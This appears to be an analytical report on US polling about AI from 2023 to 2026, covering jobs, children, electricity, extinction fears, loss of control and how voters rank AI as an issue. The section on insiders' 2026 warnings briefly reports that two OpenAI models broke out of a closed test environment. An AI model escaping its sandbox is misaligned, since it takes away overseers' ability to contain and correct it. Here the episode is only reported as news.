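| The country's | Pew (McClain and Park) | AI will lead to fewer U.S. jobs over 20 years | 64% (Aug 2024), 71% (Jun 2026) |
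| The country's | Fathom | AI will cause significant job loss, rather than create new opportunities | 44% (Sep 2024), 49% (Aug–Sep 2025) |
| The country's | Economist/YouGov | AI will reduce the number of U.S. jobs | 63% (Feb 2026), no significant change since Sep 2025 |
| Their industry's | YouGov | AI will reduce jobs in my industry | 48% (Aug 2024), 31% (Jun 2025), 41% (Apr 2026) |
| Their own | YouGov | Concerned that AI will cost me my job, hours or pay | 35% (Jul 2023), 35% (Mar 2024), 34% (Aug 2024), 35% (Jun 2025), 36% (Apr 2026) |
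| Their own | Quinnipiac University | Concerned that AI will make my job obsolete | 24% (May 2023), 21% (Apr 2025), 30% (Mar 2026) |

Four pollsters found that more people expected AI to reduce jobs nationally. Quinnipiac found the largest rise, 14 points. Unlike in its finding about harm in daily life, little of this rise came from people who previously had no opinion, whose share fell by only 2 points. The shares expecting AI to increase job opportunities and to make little difference each fell by 6 points.

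It is less certain how much of this happened in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) asked its question in August 2024 and June 2026 but not in between, so the 7-point rise could have come at any time between those dates. Bentley-Gallup's figure fell slightly in 2025 and rose only afterward. Fathom provides the best evidence for 2025. It asked people to choose between two opposing statements, one about significant job loss and the other about new opportunities. The share choosing job loss rose by 5 points in the year to September 2025, with a margin of error of about 3 points for the change. The share choosing new opportunities fell from 43% to 37%.

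The Economist/YouGov polls showed no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026. If that is right, much of Quinnipiac's rise probably took place between April and September 2025. This timing is a guess, because the two firms ask different questions of different samples.

In YouGov's list of fifteen worries, however, the replacement of human jobs was one of only two on which fewer people were very concerned in April 2026 than in March 2025. The 3-point fall is too small to mean much by itself, but almost every other worry grew, and job replacement dropped from joint fourth place to eleventh. More people seem to have come to expect job losses without more of them being very concerned about them. The previous section described a similar pattern for AI in general, where expectations became more negative but the share of people who felt "concerned" stayed the same.

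The share of employed Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Only about half of YouGov's respondents have jobs, which raises the margin of error for the change to around 8 points, but a 17-point fall is still far too big to be chance. Even so, the June figure looks more like an unusually low result than the start of a trend, and it is weak evidence that workers' views changed. By April 2026 the share was back up to 41%. Workers may really have become more optimistic about their industries in between, but that would be odd given that the same June poll recorded a jump in the share of people expecting AI to harm society. YouGov also changed how it chose its samples at some point between March and December 2024, and the August poll may have used the older method.

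### Fear for the country and fear for oneself

In April 2025, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, but only 21% of employed respondents were concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, called this the "Workforce Paradox".

Some of the gap is to be expected, because people can believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs without believing that they will lose their own. If every worker believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten, all of them should tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs, and nine in ten would be right to think that their own is safe. The national question also groups people who expect a slight decline with those who expect mass unemployment, so a large majority can say there will be fewer jobs while holding quite mild views.

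The questions also cover different periods. Pew asks about the next twenty years and Gallup about the next ten, but when a pollster asks Dana, the bookkeeper, whether she is concerned about losing her job to AI, she may well think about the next year or two. An academic in one of Fathom's focus groups expected to start worrying about their own job only in five to ten years.

Pollsters also ask everyone the question about the country, but ask only employed people the one about their own job. Employed people made up just 46% of YouGov's April 2026 sample. A student who expects AI to eliminate the entry-level jobs in her field adds to the pessimism in the national figure but isn't counted in the personal one.

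This omission probably matters, because pessimism about jobs grew more among young adults than among most people. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, according to McClain and Park, while among people 65 and over it rose from 58% to 63%. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share expecting it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

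That last rise came after the 2025 survey, so worry about jobs is a weaker explanation for why young adults turned against AI in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good rose 9 points, while national job pessimism fell 2 points. Fear for jobs fits the further rise in 2026 better.

People know from experience whether software has taken over their own work, but for the national picture they depend on news stories, company announcements and what others tell them. Direct experience of losing work to AI appears to have barely changed. In YouGov polls in both March 2025 and April 2026, 2% of Americans said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. The share who said this hadn't happened to them or anyone they knew was 76% in the first poll and 74% in the second.

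The wider labor market was also fairly healthy. U.S. unemployment was only 4.2% in July, as OODA Loop noted in its summary of the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Yet 71% of Americans in that poll were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The poll used a randomly recruited panel of 4,446 adults and has a margin of error of 1.5 points, so the 71% figure is reliable, although Ipsos measured it only once. These respondents may be right, but they were mostly making a prediction, so the growth in job pessimism owed more to what people had heard about AI than to what it had done to them.

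By 2026 personal fear may have begun to catch up. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers concerned that AI would make their job obsolete rose by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 6, and passed its 2023 level. In comments Quinnipiac University published with the results, Triantoro still found people "more willing to predict a tougher market" than to imagine losing out themselves. YouGov found almost no change over nearly the same months. Its question also covers cuts to hours and pay, which are easier to worry about than a job becoming obsolete, so YouGov may already have been counting many of the mildly worried people whom Quinnipiac picked up only later. Both firms found that personal fear was no higher in 2025 than in 2023.

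The gap between concern for oneself and concern for society extends beyond jobs. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. described a study in which the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about AI's effects. Of the respondents, 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Overall, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society.

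### Children

The best trend data on children concern schooling. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Part of the rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%. But even among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 63% to 70%. As with jobs, Quinnipiac's poll dates don't show how much of the rise happened before the end of 2025.

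In the same April 2025 poll, 83% were concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, one of the highest levels of concern in any survey that year. This included 54% who were very concerned. Generation Z was as likely to be concerned as everyone else, though less likely to be very concerned (44%). Quinnipiac didn't include the question in the trends it published in 2026, so there is no way to tell whether the worry was growing.

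Other polls found very different levels of concern. Lange and Alper reported that 36% of respondents in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI would improve education and 40% disagreed. Fathom found that 30% expected AI to harm schooling and children's well-being. In early 2026, 79% told YouGov they were concerned about children's development, but the question was about technology in general, so the figure includes worries about phones and social media.

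None of these pollsters asked the same question twice about the dangers chatbots themselves pose to children, such as romantic conversations or encouragement of self-harm, so their polls can't show whether worry about them grew. Prominent stories about these dangers in 2025 may well have alarmed parents. In Fathom's poll, about as many people strongly supported rules to keep children safe when they use AI (56%) as strongly supported rules on misinformation, hacking and privacy (55%).

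### Electricity

Pollsters have even less trend data on electricity. In August 2025, 61% of Americans were concerned about how much electricity AI needs, according to Lange and Alper. In a 2025 survey by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago and the Associated Press-NORC polling center, 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, which EPIC (2025) compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. Neither question mentions what people pay for power. Someone can worry that data centers are bad for the climate without noticing a change in their electricity bill, or vice versa.

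Electricity costs do appear as a concern in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, in which 65% opposed building an AI data center in their community and 24% supported it. Given a list of three possible reasons, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. So nearly half of all adults opposed a local data center at least partly because of electricity costs. But Quinnipiac published no 2025 figure for comparison, and offering a list probably raised all three shares.

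Between April and August 2025, Civiqs asked Americans to say in their own words how AI was unsafe and sorted the answers into eleven groups. Only 2% were mainly about the environment. The word "unsafe" may have steered people away from mentioning electricity bills and power plants, so electricity was probably more salient than the 2% figure implies. Still, these polls don't show that anger over electricity was widespread enough by the summer of 2025 to have caused the rise in negative expectations that YouGov recorded between spring and June. If electricity bills turned people against AI, they probably did so later, or mainly near data centers, in which case a national poll would barely detect it.

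### What people mention first

Deception was the most consistent worry across the different kinds of survey. It came first in Civiqs' open-ended question, where 21% of answers were mainly about false information and mistakes, another 14% were about malicious use by "bad actors", and 8% were about deepfakes and impersonation. Deepfakes topped YouGov's list in both March 2025 and April 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos and 71% worried about jobs, as OODA Loop reported. Clearer Thinking's participants read descriptions of sixteen concerns and rated how worried they were about each. Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and jobs fourth.

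Many people also said, without prompting, that they expected AI to damage human abilities. When Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, 27% mentioned the erosion of human skills and connections, the most common reason. One schoolteacher worried that children were letting AI do the hard work that real learning requires. Inaccurate information came next, at 18%, while 17% mentioned control over AI and 11% mentioned crime and other misuse. In Civiqs' survey, 11% of answers were mainly about dependence and the loss of critical thinking.

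How often people bring up jobs depends heavily on the question. Only 9% of the answers to Civiqs were mainly about jobs and the economy, but a third of people raised them in Fathom's open-ended responses. This is probably because Civiqs asked what made AI *unsafe*, and many people who fear layoffs wouldn't call them a safety problem. Some did, and they blamed employers more than the technology. "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me," one person told Civiqs. Civiqs also put each answer in a single group, so an answer that mentioned both deepfakes and layoffs counted only toward the concern expressed more strongly.

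Pew, Civiqs and Clearer Thinking each published only one set of results for 2025, so we can't tell from them whether any of these reasons was becoming more common. The results do suggest that no single grievance explained the public's unease. Every reason accounted for less than a third of the answers in both Pew's and Civiqs' surveys, and Travis M. reports that Clearer Thinking's participants were, on average, at least somewhat concerned about all sixteen items except the possibility that AI systems could suffer.

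Worries about AI acting on its own were present but not prominent. In Civiqs's survey, 8% of answers were mainly about AI becoming autonomous, almost as many as were about jobs. Clearer Thinking's participants ranked superintelligence thirteenth, below plagiarism and people passing off AI's work as their own, but only the top three concerns stood clearly above the rest, and the differences among most of the others were small enough to be due to chance. Still, participants worried more about scams than about superintelligence, even though they had just read that a superintelligence going wrong could end all life on Earth.

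## Whether fear of human extinction grew

Fear that AI will end humanity probably grew in the first half of 2025, but only back to about where it had been two years earlier. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about it rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, compared with 46% in April 2023. Later in 2025, pollsters got figures as high as 53% and as low as 16%, but they asked different questions, so those results can't show whether fear rose or fell.

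### A return toward the 2023 level

Only one poll question is usable for measuring the trend. At the start of April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In June 2025, 16% of 1,112 people asked the same question were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

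The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds the margin of error for a change between the two polls, which is about 5.7 points because each poll had a margin of about 4. YouGov rounds its figures to whole numbers, so the actual rise could have been anything from 5 to 7 points, and a 5-point rise would be within the margin of error.

Other results from the same polls make the rise more credible. If YouGov had drawn an unusually pessimistic sample in June, it would have overstated both the share fearing extinction and the share expecting AI to harm society. But the share expecting harm stayed about the same in the next three polls, so the June sample was probably not unusual. The March sample looks normal too, since the share expecting harm was almost the same in April.

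The rise looks less like new alarm when the comparison starts in 2023. That year's poll was so large that its margin of error was only about 0.7 points, and the margin for a change between it and either 2025 poll is therefore

$$\sqrt{0.7^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$$

Concern about extinction fell 9 points from April 2023 to March 2025, more than twice that margin. It then regained about two-thirds of the loss by June 2025, leaving it 3 points below its April 2023 level, a gap within the margin. Concern was therefore no higher than in 2023, and perhaps slightly lower.

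The order of the questions seems to have made little difference to the 2023 baseline. In the large poll, the extinction question came after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Those questions could have frightened people. After criticism on social media, YouGov ran a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens. The new poll left out the question about intelligence, moved the other one to after the extinction question, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. One in ten chose that answer, but the share who were concerned was again 46%.

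The timing of the 2023 polls is a bigger problem, because more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development, and YouGov may have measured unusually high concern. The firm also changed how it chose its samples between 2023 and 2025, and the large poll covered all adults, not only citizens. The comparison with 2023 is therefore less reliable than the one between March and June 2025, though the distortion would have to be large for June's 43% to be a record.

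All three readings also predate the September 2025 publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, so the book cannot explain the rise.

### Who feared extinction most

In 2023, younger adults were more worried than older adults about human extinction from AI, but less concerned about AI in general. In YouGov's follow-up poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In Pew Research Center's survey that year, 42% of the younger group and 61% of the older group were more concerned than excited about AI.

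Of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Yet in 2025, weekly users were much less likely than other people to expect AI to harm society.

This makes it hard to attribute most of the 14-point rise in general concern that Pew recorded in 2023 to fear of extinction. General concern rose by 16 points among people 65 and over and by 13 points among people under 30, even though the older group was half as likely to fear extinction. Fear of extinction fits the age pattern better in 2025, when general concern grew most among young adults. But young adults were already the age group most afraid of extinction in 2023, and they were still the least concerned about AI overall, so something else must have changed.

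The high figure for young adults may be unreliable, because careless respondents are a particular problem in opt-in polls. YouGov's follow-up poll covered nine possible causes of extinction, and 25% of people were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some of them may be anxious, but others probably ticked "concerned" each time without thinking. Without that tenth of the sample, the share concerned about AI would fall from 46% to 40%.

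### What "concerned" means

YouGov's question is ambiguous, which affects every result. Respondents can take "How concerned are you?" to mean "how likely do you think this is?" or "how bad would it be?" Dana, the bookkeeper who put the chance at one in twenty, is somewhat concerned because the outcome would be so terrible. Her brother gives the same odds but says he is not very concerned, because one in twenty seems low to him, so YouGov counts only Dana among the worried.

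YouGov's follow-up poll separated the two meanings by also asking how likely each cause was to end humanity. For AI, the totals were close, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned. But these may not be the same people, and for some causes the totals differ. An act of God seemed a likely cause to 62%, but only 42% were concerned about one.

Fewer people say they expect AI to cause human extinction when the question includes a deadline. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults on April 14, 2023, partly to check YouGov's results. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes its findings that 9% thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The polls used different scales, but the 22% seems to be about half the share who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. Rethink Priorities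 also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in everyday life about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

Naming AI may also raise the figure. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov's follow-up poll asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. That is slightly below the 46% who were concerned about AI ending it, even though AI is only one of the ways humanity could end. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it. The 3-point difference could be chance, but several other causes also scored above 43%.

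These problems make 43% a poor estimate of how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone. They affect the trend less, because the wording stayed the same. Hardly anyone can have changed their mind between March and June 2025 about how bad extinction would be, so the rise probably came from people finding it more likely or thinking about it more. It could also have come from people growing more negative about AI in general, since people who have come to dislike a technology may report more concern about any harm a pollster says it might cause.

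### AI against nuclear war and climate change

People appear much less afraid of AI when they have to choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens which causes were most likely to lead to human extinction and let them pick up to three. Only 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence", making it the fifth most common choice, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis at 15%.

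The table compares those answers with answers to the 2023 follow-up poll, in which people could say they were concerned about as many causes as they liked. The table includes the causes that appeared in some form on both lists.

| Cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, Apr 2023 | Picked among the likeliest, Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
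| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Every figure is lower in the second column, as expected when people can pick only three threats. But nuclear war's share was still more than four-fifths of its 2023 level, while AI's was about a third. Asteroids ranked below AI in 2023 but above it in the second poll. Opinion may have moved a little in the more than two years between the polls, but most of the difference surely comes from the format. Many people would call AI concerning if asked, along with several other threats, but would not name it among the first.

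The August question measured how AI compares with other threats, not how many people expect it to end humanity. Someone who ranked AI fourth wasn't counted, while someone who thought extinction was practically impossible could still pick three causes. A single poll also can't show whether AI was moving up the list. Young adults were again more likely to pick AI, at 21% of those under 30 compared with 11% of people 65 and over.

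### Whether most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity

Two months later, between October 23 and 27, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a combined 53% after rounding. Another 32% said not very likely and 14% not likely at all. These answers support a weaker claim than "53% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity", which is how the result could easily be reported.

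One in five Americans thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and a third thought it somewhat likely. The question set no deadline, so the combined 53% would include anyone who expects this to happen centuries from now.

The published answers also include no "not sure", and the likely and unlikely shares add up to 100%. When people in the same poll were asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be positive or negative, 13% said they weren't sure. If 13% had also been able to answer "not sure" about destruction, and had come equally from both sides, the 53% would have been about 46%.

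People also called nearly everything likely. They gave the following answers to the other four predictions.

| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will match humans at any intellectual task | 64% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |

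Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too intellectually advanced to control. The two views can be reconciled with careful thought, but it is more likely that many respondents were only agreeing that each prediction sounded possible. Fewer respondents called the destruction of humanity likely than any other prediction.

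Similarly, 53% called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. At least about 6% of the sample must therefore have called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. This makes sense only if a good number of people took "somewhat likely" to mean "it could happen" rather than "I expect it to happen".

The 44% who called extinction by AI likely in 2023 also can't be compared directly with the 53% in October 2025, because the questions differed. "Destroy humanity", the wording used in October, is looser than ending the human race, and the 2023 question let people answer "impossible". The October result is good evidence that the idea of AI destroying humanity was no longer strange to most Americans, but it doesn't show that more of them believed it than before.

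### Whether concern about losing control halved

Some people argue that fear of AI escaping human control has been falling, based on a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The survey was run by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to turn public unease about AI into political action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, cites it for the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

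*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the same survey very differently, reporting that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. Two of its four authors work for Seismic, the foundation that carried out the survey in June 2025 in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

Neither claim rests on the same question asked over time. Trippenbach and colleagues support theirs with a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey from 2025. Because the two surveys covered different populations, getting a figure near 60% in both doesn't show whether opinion changed. The essay doesn't give the wording of the question or name the survey behind the earlier figure, and a single survey from June 2025 could not have measured a two-year fall on its own.

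The halving is the less believable of the two. Trippenbach and colleagues were arguing that extinction warnings had failed to mobilize the public. A collapse in concern would have been their best evidence, so they are unlikely to have described concern as steady if it had halved. The press release for the report, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), doesn't list any such fall among its main findings. The 67% in the press release is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI.

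Other 2025 polls also found far more than 36% of Americans concerned about control. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reported that 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed at the end of July were concerned about AI dominating humans. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reported that 85% in the same survey were concerned about losing human oversight of AI. The 16-point gap shows how much wording matters, even among the same people. Futurism reported that 67% of respondents in the August Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI would have consequences beyond our control.

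Verasight's results also suggest that the gap between the 67% and the 36% could come from how answers were counted, though there is no proof that it did. Verasight's 69% includes 28% who were only "somewhat" concerned about AI dominating humans. Counting only those who were very or extremely concerned gives 41%. Comparing the broad total from one survey with the narrow total from another could therefore show a large fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

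YouGov's question about human oversight of decisions is the closest thing to a trend on loss of control, but it covers a shorter and later period and mixes everyday worries with catastrophic ones. Concern on that question deepened between March 2025 and April 2026.

Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). They noted that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, even after prominent warnings. Searches are a rough guide, as they acknowledge, because a frightened person may not type those words. Their conclusion is slightly at odds with the rise YouGov recorded in the spring of 2025, but it fits the longer comparison, in which fear of extinction was no higher in June 2025 than in April 2023.

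### Insiders' warnings in 2026

Warnings of extinction from people inside AI companies reached a far larger audience in 2026 than in earlier years. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million in the first 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

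Senior colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two months earlier, two OpenAI models had reportedly broken out of a closed test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" the technology. Politicians responded to Coxon within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

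None of this measures public opinion. One person can view a post several times, so Lichtenberg overstates how many people saw Coxon's post when describing its views at one point as "over 100 million accounts". Many of its readers were probably outside the United States or already interested in AI, and readers may not have believed it.

The polls Lichtenberg cites to show how the public mood had changed are about data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Other pollsters found at least 71% opposed to a data center in their own area. None of those results measures how many people feared extinction. The national surveys in the earlier sections don't show whether that fear grew either. Pew's 2026 survey, for example, ended on June 28, before the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. In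 2026 The Argument, an online magazine, did poll people on AI and the end of humanity, and the next section examines the results.

Lichtenberg suggests that anger over data centers had prepared people to listen. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, his warning had no such backlash to build on. If this is right, everyday grievances helped the extinction warning spread, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that "doomers" turned the public against AI. But the evidence is a comparison of a handful of posts that also differed in other ways, including how many senior colleagues endorsed them. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, regardless of whether it is true. In that case, the warning could have caught on partly by luck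 and then spread further because it was already popular.

Professional message testers were still cautious about raising extinction just before Coxon's post. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the most persuasive case for AI safety rules began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. AI threatening humans "all-by-itself" came after these, last in a list of future problems that began with people misusing AI.

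## Agreeing that AI could end humanity and ranking it as important

In mid-2026, about a quarter of American voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The voters who expected extinction may have been no more likely than others to name it. Many of them probably don't hold the belief firmly. Pollsters also tend to ask which problem matters most *today*, which favors living costs and current wars over a disaster people expect later.

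### Agreement with the 2023 statement

The same gap appeared in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers and executives. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. In early June, Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Asking whether people supported or opposed it gave almost the same result, with 58% in support.

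People can agree with that statement without thinking extinction is likely, because someone who puts the chance at 1% can still want governments to reduce it. The respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, though some very high guesses pulled it up. Half of the public would say about 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%.

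Most of those who agreed weren't thinking much about AI either. An estimated 68% of the public worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. The statement was also easy to agree with because it called extinction risk *a* priority, so people could agree without ranking any other issue lower.

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other priorities mattered more, and they mentioned climate change especially often. Another 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Only 9% argued that humans would stay in control, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

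The most common objection was about AI's rank among the world's problems, and some of the people who raised it may have thought AI quite dangerous. But they made up only about 11% of the whole sample (36% of the 31% who disagreed), and the researchers did not formally analyze the comments of people who agreed. The statement also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which prompted people to object that AI was not as bad as either.

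Young adults may fear extinction by AI more than older people do but still rank other priorities, such as climate change, above it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, people under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Two months later, Rethink Priorities estimated that adults aged 18 to 24 were the age group most likely to disagree with the extinction statement, though a majority of them still agreed. Among people who disagreed, 43% of the younger ones said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older ones.

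### Whether people who expect extinction put AI first

The best evidence on the gap between believing AI could end humanity and ranking it as important comes from the online magazine The Argument, which asked the same people about both. It polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, 6% listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

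Subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Only 2% of voters both agreed that AI could end humanity and ranked it as important. Comparing the share who put AI in their top two among voters who agreed and those who didn't would show whether the two views go together.

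$$\text{Expect extinction: } \frac{2}{27} \approx 7\% \qquad \text{Everyone else: } \frac{4}{73} \approx 5\%$$

The figures are too coarse to show whether people who expect extinction are slightly more likely to prioritize AI. The 2% is the difference between two rounded numbers, 27% and 25%. The first could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5% and the second from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the true overlap could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%.

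If 1% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, then fewer than 4% of those who expected extinction ranked it highly, compared with about 7% of everyone else. If the overlap was 3%, the figures were about 11% and 4%. The two rates would be equal if the overlap was 1.6%, which rounds to 2%. The published numbers therefore don't show whether expecting extinction makes a voter more likely to prioritize AI, less likely, or neither.

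About 810 people in the sample expected extinction and about 2,200 did not. The difference between the two groups is 1.9 points, and with groups of those sizes the margin of error for that difference is about 2 points, so more decimal places would not settle whether the groups differ.

Even allowing for rounding, at least 89% of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. The best estimate is that two-thirds of the voters who did choose AI didn't expect extinction, although with rounding the share could be anywhere from a little under half to about 85%. Some of those who didn't may have thought extinction unlikely but still worth preventing, and others presumably had jobs, children or data centers in mind.

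The "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong, though, because a voter who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, counts as not caring.

### AI's place on lists of issues

Other pollsters also found that few Americans put AI first, but the share who called it important varied widely with the question. The polling firm Echelon Insights asks voters to pick the country's biggest and second biggest issues from a list. AI's combined share was 3% in the news outlet Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 4% in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks answers that people give in their own words. An Associated Press-NORC poll, which EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarized, asked which issues mattered most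 to people's votes. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* described a survey by the British firm Public First.

| Pollster | Who answered | What they chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | U.S. adults, monthly, Apr–Oct 2026 | The country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% or less every month, for all "advancement of computers/technology" |
| Echelon Insights | 1,012 likely voters, June 2026 | Two biggest issues from a list of 16 | 4% |
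| The Argument, via Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | Two top issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, via EconoTimes | 1,119 U.S. adults, Oct 2026 | Most important issues for their vote, several allowed | 35% |
| Public First, via Zhang and Johnson | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries, 2026 | Top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third |

In October 2026, about a third of Americans chose AI as a leading issue in an AP-NORC poll, while almost none named it in Gallup's. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. Those shares add up to 337%, so the average person chose at least three issues. The two results can both be right, because many people counted AI among several issues but few would have volunteered it as the country's biggest problem. In Gallup's poll, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of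 living. When Pew Research Center asked voters in July which issues they most wanted candidates to discuss, fewer than 4% mentioned AI, according to *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026).

Lists like these probably understate everyday worries about AI more than catastrophic ones. Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, is afraid that software will take her job. On Echelon's list, she can choose "jobs and the economy", or "cost of living" if data centers have pushed up her electricity bill. Neither answer counts toward AI. Her brother, who fears that a superintelligence will kill everyone, has no obvious choice except AI. A low score for AI is therefore fairly good evidence that few people put extinction by AI first, but poor evidence that few people care about what AI is doing to their wages or bills. When Gallup asked registered voters about data-center construction in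 October 2026, 30% called it extremely important to their vote, as EconoTimes reported. They didn't have to choose between issues, so that figure isn't comparable to Echelon's 4%.

### What is known about 2025

There is less evidence about how important people considered AI in 2025 itself. Echelon's *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) did not include AI among its fifteen issues, though the firm had added it by April 2026.

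The best evidence from 2025 is the Seismic Foundation's June survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked below problems such as unemployment, mental health, climate change and war. But people also worry that AI will worsen unemployment and mental health, so this ranking has the same flaw as Echelon's list.

Gallup found a similar pattern in a much larger survey. Between March and October 2025, it asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem. The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Americans were unusual in naming politics most often, Axios reported in *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

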